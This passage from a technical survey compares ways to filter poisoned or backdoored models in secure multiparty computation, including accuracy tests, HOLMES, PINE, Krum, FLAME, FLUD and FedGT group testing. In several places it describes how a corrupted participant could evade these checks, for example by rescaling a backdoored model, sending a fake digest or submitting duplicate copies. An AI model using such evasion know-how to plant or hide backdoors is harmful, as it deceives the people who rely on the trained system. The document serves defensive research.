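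With so few examples, however, the filter can spot only large differences in accuracy. The 92 are enough because the threshold of 0.3 lies far below the score of an honest model. Hoeffding's inequality shows what a finer test would take. If a model's true accuracy is γ above or below the threshold, the chance that V independent examples put it on the wrong side is at most exp(−2Vγ²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability ε gives

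V = ln(1/ε) / (2γ²).

The next table applies the formula with ε = 0.01 and estimates the cost for ten owners from SafeNet's four-server figures.

| Gap to the threshold (γ) | Validation examples | Secure predictions | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 58 | 580 | 3 s | 0.7 GB |
| 10 points | 231 | 2,310 | 14 s | 3 GB |
| 5 points | 922 | 9,220 | 55 s | 12 GB |
| 1 point | 23,026 | 230,260 | 23 min | 293 GB |

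Halving γ, the gap between a model's accuracy and the threshold, quadruples the number of examples needed. If two models are five points apart and the threshold is midway between them, γ is 2.5 points and separating them takes about 3,700 examples.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy, which makes it conservative. For a model with accuracy near 85%, the usual normal approximation gives about 280 examples instead of 922 for a gap of five percentage points. The number of examples still grows with the inverse square of the gap.

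By the same formula, SafeNet's 6,000 examples are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about two percentage points. The experiment needed far less precision, since a typical owner's model scored 72%, 42 points above the threshold.

More validation examples reduce chance errors but not errors from false labels, which can change a model's score by 20 points when two of the ten owners are corrupted. With labels that unreliable, it makes little sense to use 293 gigabytes to measure accuracy to within one point. A large validation set is worthwhile only if the owners trust its labels, and even then it will not expose a backdoored model that scores as well as the models from honest owners.

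### Stopping a test early

The servers can detect a very bad model quickly, so they could stop testing each model as soon as the result is clear. The classic method is the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the owners want to tell a model with 80% accuracy from one with 70%, with a 1% chance of error either way. A test of fixed length takes about 400 examples. In Wald's test, each correct answer adds ln(0.8/0.7) to a running score and each wrong answer subtracts ln(0.3/0.2). The model passes when the score reaches 4.6 and fails when it reaches −4.6. On average this takes about 175 examples for the 80% model and 160 for the 70% model, less than half as many as the fixed-length test.

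To stop early, the servers have to know when the test ends, and that reveals a good deal about the model. In this example, a model that guesses at random among ten classes fails after about 13 examples on average. One with 95% accuracy passes after about 43, and one with 75% accuracy, right in the middle, takes almost 400. No model can pass before the 35th example, so any test that ends sooner must be a rejection. Early stopping would therefore undo much of the secrecy of the pass bits.

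The servers could limit the leak by checking the scores only once or twice, or by stopping only when every model has a result. The second option reveals a single number about the whole group, but all the models must then be tested until the most borderline one has a result. The servers would also have to shuffle the validation examples so that a corrupted owner could not get its own examples used first.

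Small batches also take longer per example, because they spread the network delay over fewer examples. In one test by Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues, the version of their framework that uses graphics processors (GPUs) handled 42 small photographs a second in batches of 192 and 295 a second in batches of 12,288. A stopping rule that halves the number of examples could easily increase the total time if it processes them in small batches.

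### Sharing most of the model

Owners often start from the same pretrained network and retrain only the last few layers. The servers can then run the shared layers once per example and repeat only the final layers for each owner. If the shared layers take B units of compute and one owner's final layers take h, running ten models takes B + 10h per example instead of 10B + 10h.

On Fashion-MNIST, Chaudhari and colleagues found that when the models shared every layer except a retrained last one, a SafeNet query took 1.62 times as long as a query to a single model and sent 1.26 times as much data. Without sharing, it took about eight times as long as a single-model query. The filter also runs all the models on the same examples, so sharing layers should cut its time to roughly a fifth. Sharing also speeds up every later query, which a smaller validation set does not.

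A larger shared part makes the relative overhead of the extra models smaller. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the shared part was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. One secure prediction with a single model took 59.9 seconds and 6.5 gigabytes, and the ensemble of ten added only about 7 megabytes. But the shared part was still so slow that a validation set of 5,000 pictures (a tenth of the training set) would take three and a half days.

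If the pretrained network is public, each owner can run it on its own validation pictures in the clear and share only the output, so the servers don't need to run it. By the figures above, the servers would then exchange about 8 megabytes per example instead of 6.5 gigabytes. A corrupted owner could submit outputs that no real picture would produce, but it can already submit any pictures and labels it likes.

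*CryptPEFT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a single model with semi-honest parties. The user runs a public image network in the clear, and only a small private module, called an adapter, runs inside MPC. The system was 20.6 to 291 times as fast as the methods they compared it with. On CIFAR-100 it took 2.26 seconds per prediction and reached 85.5% accuracy.

Gaining this speed can reduce accuracy. Standard adapters feed their results back into the main network, which would require decrypting those results along the way. When Xia and colleagues removed this feedback, one standard type of adapter lost 1.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and fell from 92% to 63% on photographs of house numbers. They recovered part of the loss on CIFAR-100 with a new adapter that uses mostly additions and multiplications. Owners whose data look very different from the pictures in the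 pretraining set will probably lose the most accuracy.

Sharing part of the network would make filtering more efficient, but the shared part could contain a backdoor. Sharing also makes the owners' models more alike, so they lose some of the independence that makes voting worthwhile.

### Skipping test examples

Another way to reduce the work comes from research on dividing credit among participants in federated learning. The standard measure is the Shapley value, a participant's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which participants could join. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with no participants, 80% with A alone, 70% with B alone and 86% with both. A adds 30 points if it joins first and 16 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 23. B adds 20 points if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 13. The two values add up to the total gain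 of 36 points.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every possible group of participants. Five participants form 31 groups, and 20 form more than a million. An accuracy filter needs much less computation because it tests only m models.

Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2023) looked for ways to speed this up in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. Their baseline encrypts both the models and the test data, so the server has to multiply one encrypted number by another, which is very slow. Their faster protocol, SecSV, encrypts only the models and secret-shares the test data between two servers. Each server multiplies the encrypted model by its own unencrypted share of the test data.

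SecSV also skips some test examples. If the models of two groups both classify an example correctly, SecSV counts it as correct for the average of the two models without running the averaged model on it. This is always right for linear models, because a class that scores highest in both models also scores highest in any weighted average of them. For neural networks, the rule was wrong for a tiny share of examples.

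With five participants, SecSV was 7.2 to 36.6 times as fast as the baseline. Skipping examples made it 1.7 to 3.7 times as fast, and the rest of the speedup came mainly from faster multiplications. For a small image network on handwritten digits, SecSV cut the time from 76 hours to about three. On small test sets, skipping could slow simple models down, because picking out the remaining examples took longer than running the models on them.

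These experiments used averaged federated models, not ensembles. SecSV's skipping would not make an accuracy filter faster, because SecSV still tests each participant's own model on the full test set, which takes the same m × V predictions as the filter. The skipping saves work only on the combined models.

For an ensemble, though, computing Shapley values would require no extra secure predictions. Once the servers have every model's vote on every validation example, they can find any group's answer by adding up its members' votes and picking the class with the highest total. Ten owners form 1,023 groups, so the servers would have to pick a winning class about 100,000 times for 100 examples. Zheng and colleagues did not test this method, but it would take far less computation than running the combined models of federated learning.

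In any case, their protocol would be risky to use against corrupted owners because it assumes that everyone follows the rules. Participants decrypt the intermediate results and compute the activation functions themselves, so a corrupted one could return false values and ruin an honest model's score. One server also learns which examples each model gets right, which reveals much more than a pass bit. A Shapley value based on clean test data is no better than the accuracy filter at exposing backdoors.

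### Faster secure predictions

SafeNet can run on any MPC protocol that supports the usual machine learning operations, so it gets faster as secure prediction does. Secure prediction has become much faster since SafeNet was tested. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues compared their framework with Piranha, the fastest of more than 50 earlier frameworks in a 2023 survey. Piranha runs everything on GPUs, which suit multiplications but not the bit-by-bit work of comparisons. The newer framework does comparisons on ordinary processors, packing the same bit of many numbers together so that one instruction handles hundreds of them.

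With four servers and malicious security, it classified 1,034 CIFAR-10 images a second with AlexNet, an older image network, while Piranha classified nine. At these speeds, a filter that needs 60,000 secure predictions would take about a minute, compared with nearly two hours on Piranha. SafeNet's own filter ran at about 170 predictions a second on a much smaller network. The tests used different hardware, so the figures do not give an exact speed-up.

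Large networks benefit even more. With three semi-honest servers, the framework processed about eight full-size photographs a second with ResNet-50, the network that took 59.9 seconds per prediction in SafeNet's test. At that rate, the 5,000 validation pictures would take about ten minutes instead of three and a half days. Part of the difference comes from better machines and from batches of 192 pictures, but a filter can also use large batches because all its examples are available from the start.

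The framework can also check only eight of the 32 bits in each comparison. This made predictions about 10% faster on large networks and more than twice as fast on some small ones, at the risk of an occasional wrong result. A few wrong results matter less in a filter than in a live query, because the filter only estimates an average.

*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (November 2026) reported an average of under 10 milliseconds per prediction with two servers, which was the slowest arrangement in SafeNet's tests. The system won its track in a privacy competition for predicting how drugs interact with proteins. But its model weights are public, while a filter has to keep each owner's model secret. It also relies on a trusted dealer, an outside party that supplies the servers with matching random material in advance. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues point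 out that timings reported for such systems usually exclude the preparation of that material.

Further gains of this sort may be harder to find, because faster processors will not help much once the servers spend most of their time sending data. On large neural networks, the framework of Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues already used more than 70% of a 25-gigabit-per-second connection, and *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* also identifies communication between servers as the main remaining bottleneck. To reduce the overhead further, the servers will have to send less data per prediction or make fewer predictions.

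## Cheaper checks on inputs, norms and distances

A filter can avoid secure predictions by testing the statistics of an owner's records, the length of a model update, or its distance from the other updates. Researchers developed these checks for pooled training and federated learning, and some take thousands of times less work than a straightforward encrypted version of the same check. Most are of little use for judging a model that an owner has trained alone.

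### Statistical tests on the owners' records

*HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for checking datasets before pooled training. A bank could use it to find out whether every age in another bank's file is plausible, or whether the mix of customers matches the census. Most of the work in each test concerns one owner's records, so that owner can do it in plaintext and the others only have to verify the result. In ordinary MPC, all the owners would compute each test together.

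They verify it with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else. Verifying a result often takes less work than computing it. For example, to show without a secure division that the mean of N call durations is 12.34, truncated to two decimals, the owner supplies 1234 and proves that 100 times the total is at least 1234N and less than 1235N.

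HOLMES runs in five steps:

1. Each owner secret-shares its records for the later training. It also commits to them, which means sending a sealed copy that it cannot change afterwards.
2. Only then do the owners announce which tests they want, so nobody can adjust their records to pass.
3. The owners check that the shared records match the sealed ones.
4. Each owner proves its statistics to every other owner. Different pairs of owners can do this at the same time.
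5. If a test compares several owners' data, a short MPC computation combines the proven statistics and returns pass or fail.

The third step matters because an owner could otherwise pass the tests with one dataset and train on another. The owners draw a random number β and combine the records x₁, …, x_N into a single fingerprint,

r + x₁β + x₂β² + … + x_Nβᴺ,

where r is a random number that hides the result. They work it out from the shares and compare it with the sealed copy. If the two datasets differ, their fingerprints agree for at most N values of β. In the bank example below, N is about 865,000 and β has more than 10¹⁸ possible values, so the chance of a false match is less than one in a trillion.

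In HOLMES, each of the m owners gives m − 1 proofs and checks m − 1, so the running time grows in proportion to m. If the owners instead run the tests jointly in MPC, the time grows with m², or with m³ if each owner asks for different tests. Checking that 100,000 values per owner lie in a small range took HOLMES 3.4 seconds with two owners and 31 seconds with ten. The joint computation took 35 seconds with two owners and 43 minutes with ten.

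### Testing many attributes at once

Tests on combinations of attributes are harder. In the bank data that Chang and colleagues used, age, job, marital status and education form 37,500 possible combinations. A χ² test counts the records in each combination and compares the counts with those expected. To hide which combination a record belongs to, an encrypted program has to update all 37,500 counters for every record. Chang and colleagues put the time at about 100,000 seconds, more than a day.

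HOLMES avoids building this histogram by keeping 200 running totals. It gives each combination a random list of 200 signs, each +1 or −1. For every record, the owner adds the signs of that record's combination to the totals, one sign per total. Each final total is the sum of the histogram's counts, each multiplied by its random sign. Anyone can compute the same signed sums for the expected histogram, because the expected counts are public.

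Suppose that the real histogram differs from the expected one by 3 in one place and by −4 in another. The squared distance between them is 9 + 16 = 25. A signed sum of the two differences is 1 or −1 if the signs are equal and 7 or −7 if they are not. The squares, 1 and 49, average 25. The same holds for any number of combinations, because the cross terms cancel on average. The owners therefore accept the data if

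(s₁ − q₁)² + … + (s₂₀₀ − q₂₀₀)² ≤ 200T,

where the s values are the real totals, the q values are the expected ones and T is the largest squared distance that the test allows. With 200 sums the typical error in the squared distance is about 10%, however many combinations there are.

Statisticians call this a random projection. The work per record depends on the 200 totals rather than the number of combinations. HOLMES generates the signs with a number-theoretic function that takes eight operations per sign inside a proof. For four attributes with 25 values each, Chang and colleagues estimate that the method is about 10,000 times as fast as updating every counter.

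For two banks, each with 41,188 records of 21 attributes, a full set of tests took 29 seconds, including 22 seconds for the four-attribute test. With two to ten owners, HOLMES was 77 to 264 times as fast as running the same tests jointly in MPC.

That comparison uses a slow form of MPC, in which every owner takes part and all but one may be malicious. MPC among three or four servers is much faster, so a consortium that uses it would gain less from HOLMES. HOLMES also needs every owner online to exchange proofs, while SafeNet's owners can leave once they have submitted their shares.

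### What the statistical tests miss

Chang and colleagues measured how much tampering the tests tolerate. They took 40,000 simulated values with a standard deviation of 10, assigned half to an attacker, and moved the attacker's values by one unit at a time. The χ² tests failed once the attacker had changed about 5% of its values. The t-test, which compares means, failed at about 10%, and the F-test, which compares variances, at about 13%.

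A backdoor can need far fewer records. If a corrupted bank hid 100 poisoned payments among 41,188 records, they would make up 0.24% of the file. A test on age and occupation would not check the link between a reference code and the label "approved". A test on that pair of attributes might find the backdoor, but the owners would first have to guess the trigger. Chang and colleagues offer no formal guarantee against poisoning and acknowledge that an attacker can corrupt a model with data practically indistinguishable from honest records.

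Honest owners can also fail. At the usual 5% significance level, one honest dataset in 20 fails any given test by chance. If ten honest owners each take four independent tests, the chance of at least one failure is 87%. An owner with unusual records, such as the children's hospital, would fail many tests because its records really are different. Repeated tests also leak information. An owner who asks whether another's mean is 0.01, then 0.02 and so on will eventually learn it. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest a fixed list of permitted tests or a limit on the number of tests.

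For an ensemble, the main problem is that the tests examine data, but the owner submits a model. A corrupted owner can commit to a flawless dataset, pass every test and then submit a model trained on something else. To prevent this, the owner would have to prove every step of the model's training on the committed records. The tests would still be useful for SafeNet owners who leave their training to the servers. They could also check the proportions of labels in each owner's validation examples, which would catch crude mislabelling.

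### Proofs that an update is short

In federated learning, the servers can stop a participant from dominating the average by rejecting any update whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit. The servers cannot read secret-shared updates, so each participant has to prove that its update is within the limit.

An update's length is hard to check because secret sharing uses arithmetic that wraps round. In the earlier modulo 100 example, the vector (6, 8) has a squared length of 36 + 64 = 100, which wraps round to 0. A participant could therefore pass off a very long update as a short one. Older protocols prevent this by splitting every entry into bits and sharing each bit as a full-sized number. According to *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024), this increases communication by more than 1,500%.

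PINE avoids splitting the entries. The participant first proves that the sum of squares modulo q is at most the limit B. The true sum is then either at most B or at least q. In the main test, the length limit was 2¹⁵ and q was about 2⁶⁴, so an update that exceeded the limit could pass this check only if it were at least 131,000 times as long as the limit.

A gap that wide is easy to detect. PINE multiplies each entry by a random −1, 0 or 1 and adds the results. In a short update, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the sum stays small. In an update long enough to wrap, the sum is probably large. The participant splits only a modest number of such sums into bits to prove that they are small. In the settings that Rothblum and colleagues tested, a cheat would succeed with probability about 2⁻⁵⁰.

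The extra communication grows roughly with the square root of the number of entries, d, so it becomes negligible for large models:

| Entries in the update (d) | Extra communication with PINE |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.13% |

An update with a million entries takes 8 megabytes, and its proof takes about 39 kilobytes. Each participant proves only its own update, so the total grows in proportion to m. The updates stay secret even if one of the two servers is malicious, as long as the servers don't collude.

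A length limit works because it stops participants from scaling up their updates to cancel out the averaging. If 20 participants may each send an update of length at most 1, a corrupted participant can move the average by at most 1/20 per round. It can still push the average in the same direction every round, and Rothblum and colleagues note that no method can completely prevent this kind of poisoning.

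In an ensemble that votes, the length of a model's weight vector means very little. A classifier picks the class with the highest score. If its owner multiplies all the weights and biases of the last layer by 0.01, every score shrinks by the same factor and the same class wins. An owner can also rescale other layers. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, halving one layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights changes no answers. A corrupted owner could therefore shrink a backdoored model to meet the limit without changing its votes.

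Proofs of this kind would matter more if the owners ran their own models and submitted only votes. A vote should contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and without a proof a corrupted owner could enter 50 for its favoured class. SafeNet does not have this problem because the servers compute the votes themselves.

### Comparing updates with one another

A corrupted update may have a normal length but point in an unusual direction, so other filters compare the participants' updates with one another. The best-known early example is Krum (2017), which adds up the distances from each update to its m − t − 2 closest neighbors and selects the update with the smallest total.

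Suppose that five participants send the one-number updates 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 9, and that one of them may be corrupted. Krum scores each update by its distances to its two nearest neighbours. These distances total 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 15.1, so Krum selects 1.1, which has the lowest total. The attacker's 9 has no effect, but Krum also discards three honest updates.

Discarding so much lowers accuracy. Gehlhar and colleagues compared 14 ways of combining updates on the phone data from 30 people, with six of them corrupted in the attacks. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 97% accuracy and Krum reached 88%. Krum's accuracy fell to 65% under an attack designed specifically against it.

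FLAME, a later scheme, keeps more of the honest updates. Yordanov (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes how it works. FLAME first computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates,

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which depends only on the angle between them. An attacker cannot change it by scaling an update up or down. A clustering algorithm then looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the participants, and FLAME drops everyone outside it. Next, it shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median. Finally, it averages the updates and adds random noise to drown out what is left of a backdoor.

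In the comparison by Gehlhar and colleagues, FLAME's accuracy stayed between 94% and 96% under all seven attacks. FLAME needs an honest majority, since otherwise the corrupted updates could form the largest group. It also treats every round separately, so it cannot build up evidence against a participant who is slightly suspicious each time.

Only FLAME's clustering could transfer to an ensemble. Its other steps, shortening updates and adding noise, limit how much an update can change an average, and an ensemble votes instead of averaging.

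### What the comparisons cost under encryption

Comparing every pair of m updates takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons of d multiplications each, so the work grows with m²d. Gehlhar and colleagues tested Krum and FLAME only without encryption. For their encrypted tests, they chose a rule that compares each update with one trusted update, which takes m comparisons, because it suited MPC best of the three most robust rules. With three servers, two of which could be malicious, 50 rounds still took 57 terabytes of traffic and 17.6 hours, compared with 3.6 terabytes and 4.9 hours for plain averaging.

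Yordanov ran all of FLAME inside MPC with malicious security. The updates had 100,000 entries, and the table gives the figures for one round.

| Participants | Cosine distances, time | Cosine distances, traffic | All of FLAME, time | All of FLAME, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 s | 320 MB | 6.4 s | 385 MB |
| 20 | 6.7 s | 1,280 MB | 13.9 s | 1,401 MB |
| 30 | 14.8 s | 2,881 MB | 24.3 s | 3,054 MB |
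| 50 | 41.1 s | 8,002 MB | 55.0 s | 8,289 MB |

With 50 participants, computing the distances took three quarters of the time and generated almost all the traffic. Clustering under encryption took 0.05 seconds. Yordanov had replaced FLAME's original clustering algorithm with a simpler one, and measured only the overhead, not whether the simplified version still stops attacks. To save work, a second version revealed the lengths and angles of the updates to the servers, but it was only two seconds faster.

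The traffic is 32 bytes per multiplication if the program compares each pair of participants twice, once in each direction. Comparing each pair once would halve the traffic. A server in this protocol also sends exactly 32 bytes to use up one Beaver triple, so the figures probably leave out the work of making the triples, which can be heavy. Gehlhar and colleagues used the same protocol with two servers, and even plain averaging of 30 small updates took 24 gigabytes per round.

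Many protocols for three or four servers with an honest majority send a single message for a whole sum of products. Using one could remove most of the traffic. One comparison would then need about the same traffic for a million entries as for ten, and only the servers' own arithmetic would grow with d. Yordanov didn't test such a protocol.

Even without this reduction, computing distances takes far less work than testing accuracy. A fully connected network uses each of its weights once per prediction, so computing the distance between two models takes about as many multiplications as one secure prediction and none of the comparisons that a prediction performs between layers. Ten models require 45 pairwise distances, whereas an accuracy filter with only 92 validation examples would require 920 secure predictions.

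### Shorter digests

Comparing summaries of the updates also reduces the work. *Enhancing Security and Privacy in Federated Learning using Update Digests and Voting-Based Defense* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents FLUD, a system in which each participant cuts its update into blocks of 4,096 entries and keeps only the largest absolute value in each block. An update with 4.9 million entries shrinks to a digest of about 1,200 numbers. The participant secret-shares the digest along with the update.

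Two semi-honest servers then compute the distances between the digests. Each participant "votes" for the half of the group closest to it, and the servers average the updates of those with votes from at least half the participants. These votes only select updates and are separate from the votes of an ensemble. The table shows how much work it takes to compute all the distances among 20 participants.

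| Task | Entries in the update | Full updates | Digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4.9 million | 5,757 s, 14.2 GB | 3.2 s, 3.5 MB |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 1.5 million | 1,752 s, 4.3 GB | 1.8 s, 1.1 MB |
| MNIST digits | 136,000 | 155 s, 395 MB | 1.0 s, 0.1 MB |

Digests, which summarize the updates, unexpectedly caught more attacks than the full updates did. With eight of the 20 participants corrupted, distances between full updates failed to stop the backdoor on the two larger networks. With digests, the backdoor worked on about 4% of the CIFAR-10 test images. This is probably because small differences across millions of entries obscure the signal in a full distance, while the block maxima pick out places where an update is unusually large or small. The block size matters, though. When a single block covered the whole update, the backdoor worked 48% of the time.

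FLUD did worse when the participants' data differed strongly. In the most uneven setting tested, where many participants held mostly one class, it was less accurate than plain averaging under three of the attacks. When data differ this much, honest updates lie far apart and the corrupted ones no longer stand out.

Participants compute their own digests, and the servers never check that a digest belongs to its update. A corrupted participant who knows the scheme could therefore send a poisoned update with the digest of an honest one. None of the eight attacks tested did this. The servers could compute the digests themselves, but finding the maxima would take a secure comparison for nearly every entry, about 98 million for 20 CIFAR-10 updates. Participants could instead prove that their digests match their updates, which would add some overhead.

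The random projection in HOLMES would close this gap with little overhead, although nobody has tested it for this purpose in the work described here. Each server could apply 200 public lists of random signs to its own shares without exchanging messages, reducing 4.9 million entries to 200 totals that no participant could falsify. The servers would have to draw the signs after the updates arrive, or an attacker could design an update that the projection fails to detect. But a random projection approximates the ordinary distance between full updates, and that distance did not reveal the backdoor in FLUD's tests.

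### Finding a reference point

All these rules need an estimate of what an honest update looks like, and most base it on the majority. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that at least two participants are known to be honest. The server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most, projects every update onto them and looks for clusters among the resulting two-dimensional points. It uses the distances between the known honest participants' points to decide how close together the members of a cluster should be.

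Honest participants with unusual data may send updates that fall outside the main cluster. EnCAgg therefore trains a small generator to place artificial points along the cluster's edge, then runs the clustering again. The added points can connect an honest update just outside the edge to the cluster. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to counter attackers who poison some rounds and behave well in others. They report that it was more robust than the methods they compared it with, whether few or many participants were malicious.

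The clusters are easier to separate in two dimensions, but the method still takes a lot of computation under encryption because the server must process the full updates to find the two directions. Li and colleagues consider this kind of analysis too slow for most uses of MPC. In EnCAgg, the server sees every update unencrypted.

The average of all the updates is a simpler reference point. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, scale every update to the same length, average them and drop those whose cosine similarity to the average falls below a threshold. This takes m comparisons instead of m(m − 1)/2. They also avoid square roots and divisions, which are slow in proofs and in MPC alike. For an update u, an average a and a threshold h, they test whether

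(a · u)² ≥ h² |a|² |u|² and a · u ≥ 0.

The second condition is necessary because squaring would make an update that points the wrong way look like one that points the right way.

The average includes the corrupted updates, so it moves towards them. Suppose there are ten updates of equal length, with the honest ones all pointing in one direction and the corrupted ones all pointing in another, at right angles to the first. With two corrupted updates, the honest ones have a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the average and the corrupted ones 0.24, so a threshold of 0.9 separates them. With four corrupted updates, the similarities are 0.83 and 0.55, so the same threshold rejects all ten updates.

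The method worked better in practice than this example might suggest. With 30 participants who trained on handwritten characters, it classified every participant correctly under five of six attacks. Under the sixth, it classified 91% correctly when 10% of the participants were corrupted and 81% when 40% were. Across three datasets, the attacks reduced the final model's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average. The reduction was only 1.8 points with an earlier method by some of the same researchers, but that method uses steps that are impractical to prove.

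The system's main purpose is to let outsiders check the filtering. The central server publishes proofs that it computed the similarities correctly, dropped only the updates below the threshold and averaged the rest. The proofs do not reveal which participants it dropped, or how many, so an attacker gets no feedback for its next attempt. At the scale Lesaignoux and colleagues tested, the server could produce the proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. The system protects against a dishonest server, but it does not keep the updates private from the server, which sees all of them.

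### Distances between separately trained models

None of these experiments used an ensemble of separately trained models, so whether distances would work there is untested, but there is good reason to expect problems. In federated learning, all participants start each round from the same shared model, so the same entry means the same thing in every update. When owners each train a neural network from their own random starting point, entries in the same position no longer correspond across models.

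A very small network shows why. Suppose that it has one input x and two hidden nodes, and that it computes

3 max(0, x) + 5 max(0, −x).

Its weights are (1, −1, 3, 5), with the hidden layer's weights first. Swapping the two nodes gives (−1, 1, 5, 3). Both networks compute the same function, but the distance between their weights is 4. If an attacker instead changes the original network's last weight from 5 to 4, the distance is only 1, but the network gives different answers for every negative input. A filter based on distance would therefore rank the altered network above the swapped one.

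The nodes in a 128-node hidden layer, as in SafeNet's Fashion-MNIST networks, can be arranged in more than 10²¹⁵ orders without changing the network's outputs. Separately trained networks also differ in ways that reordering cannot undo. As a rough approximation, honest networks would therefore all be about equally far from one another, and a filter would find no cluster.

Corrupted owners could exploit this. Suppose eight honest owners each submit a network, and two corrupted owners submit identical copies of a backdoored one. Apart from the two copies, any two networks are a distance D apart. Krum scores each network by adding up the distances to its six nearest neighbours. An honest network scores 6D, but a corrupted one scores 5D because its copy is at distance zero, so Krum would select a corrupted network. FLAME's clustering would do no better. It would keep either all the honest networks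 or none of them, depending on how close together the members of a cluster have to be.

The owners could start training from the same random weights without extra overhead. This would make their networks more comparable at first, but the networks could still diverge over a full training run on different data. The servers could also try to match the nodes of each pair of networks before comparing them, but they would have to solve a matching problem for every layer under encryption, which would remove much of the saving.

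Distances between model weights are more meaningful for simpler models. Logistic regression has no hidden nodes to reorder, and with the usual penalty on large weights, training has a single best solution, so two owners with similar data should arrive at similar weights.

The same reasoning applies when the owners share a pretrained network and retrain only the last layer, because each weight then refers to the same feature in every model. With ResNet-50 and ten classes, the last layer has about 20,000 weights. Comparing ten owners would take roughly 900,000 multiplications and, at 32 bytes each, about 30 megabytes of traffic. One secure prediction with the full network takes 6.5 gigabytes. The check would be worth trying, but the servers should first rescale the last layers to equal length, since an owner can change the length without changing any vote. An honest owner with unusual data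 would still look like an outlier, as in FLUD's tests on uneven data.

For networks that share nothing, the servers would have to compare the models' predictions. They could run all the models on the same examples and count how often each pair agrees. The order of the hidden nodes would not matter, and the examples would need no labels, so corrupted owners could not distort the test by mislabelling their share of the examples. But this takes as many secure predictions as the accuracy filter. If that filter has already run, the servers can reuse its votes and count the agreements with very little extra work.

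Agreement could distinguish two models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. With two classes, models that are each right 80% of the time can agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of examples. Low agreement could indicate tampering or unusual data. A backdoored model that behaves like the honest models on ordinary records would agree with them as often as they agree with one another.

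## Testing and training in groups of owners

If only a few models are bad, the servers could test several together instead of one at a time and clear a whole group with one good result.

Group testing began in 1943, when the economist Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples from army recruits to screen them for syphilis. The laboratory tests each pool and then tests the individual samples only if the pool is positive. If 1% of recruits are infected and each pool holds 11 samples, about 90% of the pools test negative, and the laboratory needs roughly 20 tests per 100 recruits.

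The saving disappears as infections become common. With 20% infected, the best pool size is three, and 100 recruits take 82 tests. Above about 31%, no pool size helps. In 1960 Peter Ungar proved that if infections are independent, no scheme of any kind beats testing everyone separately above 38%. If the uncorrupted models in an ensemble are accurate, a majority vote can still be right when almost half the models are corrupted, including at levels of corruption where group testing no longer saves any tests.

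### Finding a corrupted owner with overlapping groups

Dorfman's method needs a second round of tests for every positive pool. If the groups overlap, one round can be enough. Suppose that six owners, A to F, form four groups, and that each owner belongs to two of them. An assignment matrix records who is in which group:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
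| Group 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If B is corrupted, groups 1 and 3 fail. Group 2 passes, which clears A, D and E, and group 4 passes, which clears C, E and F. This leaves only B, so the corrupted owner is found with four tests instead of six.

Now suppose that group 3 passes by mistake. Every owner is then in a group that passed, even though group 1 failed, so at least one result must be wrong. A decoder can compare the probabilities of the possible explanations. If each owner has a 10% chance of being corrupted and each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 75% chance that no owner is corrupted, while A, B and C each have about an 8% chance of being corrupted, so the decoder would probably fail to identify B.

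A false alarm can make a filter remove honest owners. If group 2 fails by mistake along with groups 1 and 3, then A, B and D each have about a 56% probability of being corrupted. A filter that drops everyone above 50% would remove the honest owners A and D along with B.

Each test has two possible results, so L tests can distinguish at most 2ᴸ possible sets of corrupted owners, however the owners are grouped. The table shows the fewest tests that could identify the corrupted owners among 100, even if every test were perfect and the number of corrupted owners were known.

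| Corrupted owners out of 100 | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 44 |
| 20 | 69 |
| 30 | 85 |

On the digits 1 and 7, SafeNet's vote withstood nine corrupted owners out of 20. Identifying those nine would take at least 18 group tests, only two fewer than testing each owner separately. Real schemes need more, because some tests have to make up for errors in the others.

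### FedGT step by step

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, applied overlapping groups to federated learning, and their journal version (2025) improved the test. Instead of one secure aggregation over all participants, FedGT runs one inside each group, so the server sees one combined model per group. In the main experiments, 15 participants form eight groups of four, so each participant belongs to about two groups. The whole procedure takes place in a single training round:

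1. The members of each group combine their models by secure aggregation, and the server receives the eight results unencrypted.
2. The server runs each combined model on 100 labelled examples of its own and records the accuracy. It also reduces the weights of the last layer to one number, the model's position along the direction in which the eight models differ most.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the groups by these two numbers, since groups with equally many corrupted members tend to lie close together. The server counts the cluster with the highest average accuracy as clean and all the other groups as contaminated.
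4. A decoder calculates how likely each participant is to be corrupted, assuming that each test is wrong 5% of the time.
5. The server drops the suspects, and training continues with everyone else under ordinary secure aggregation.

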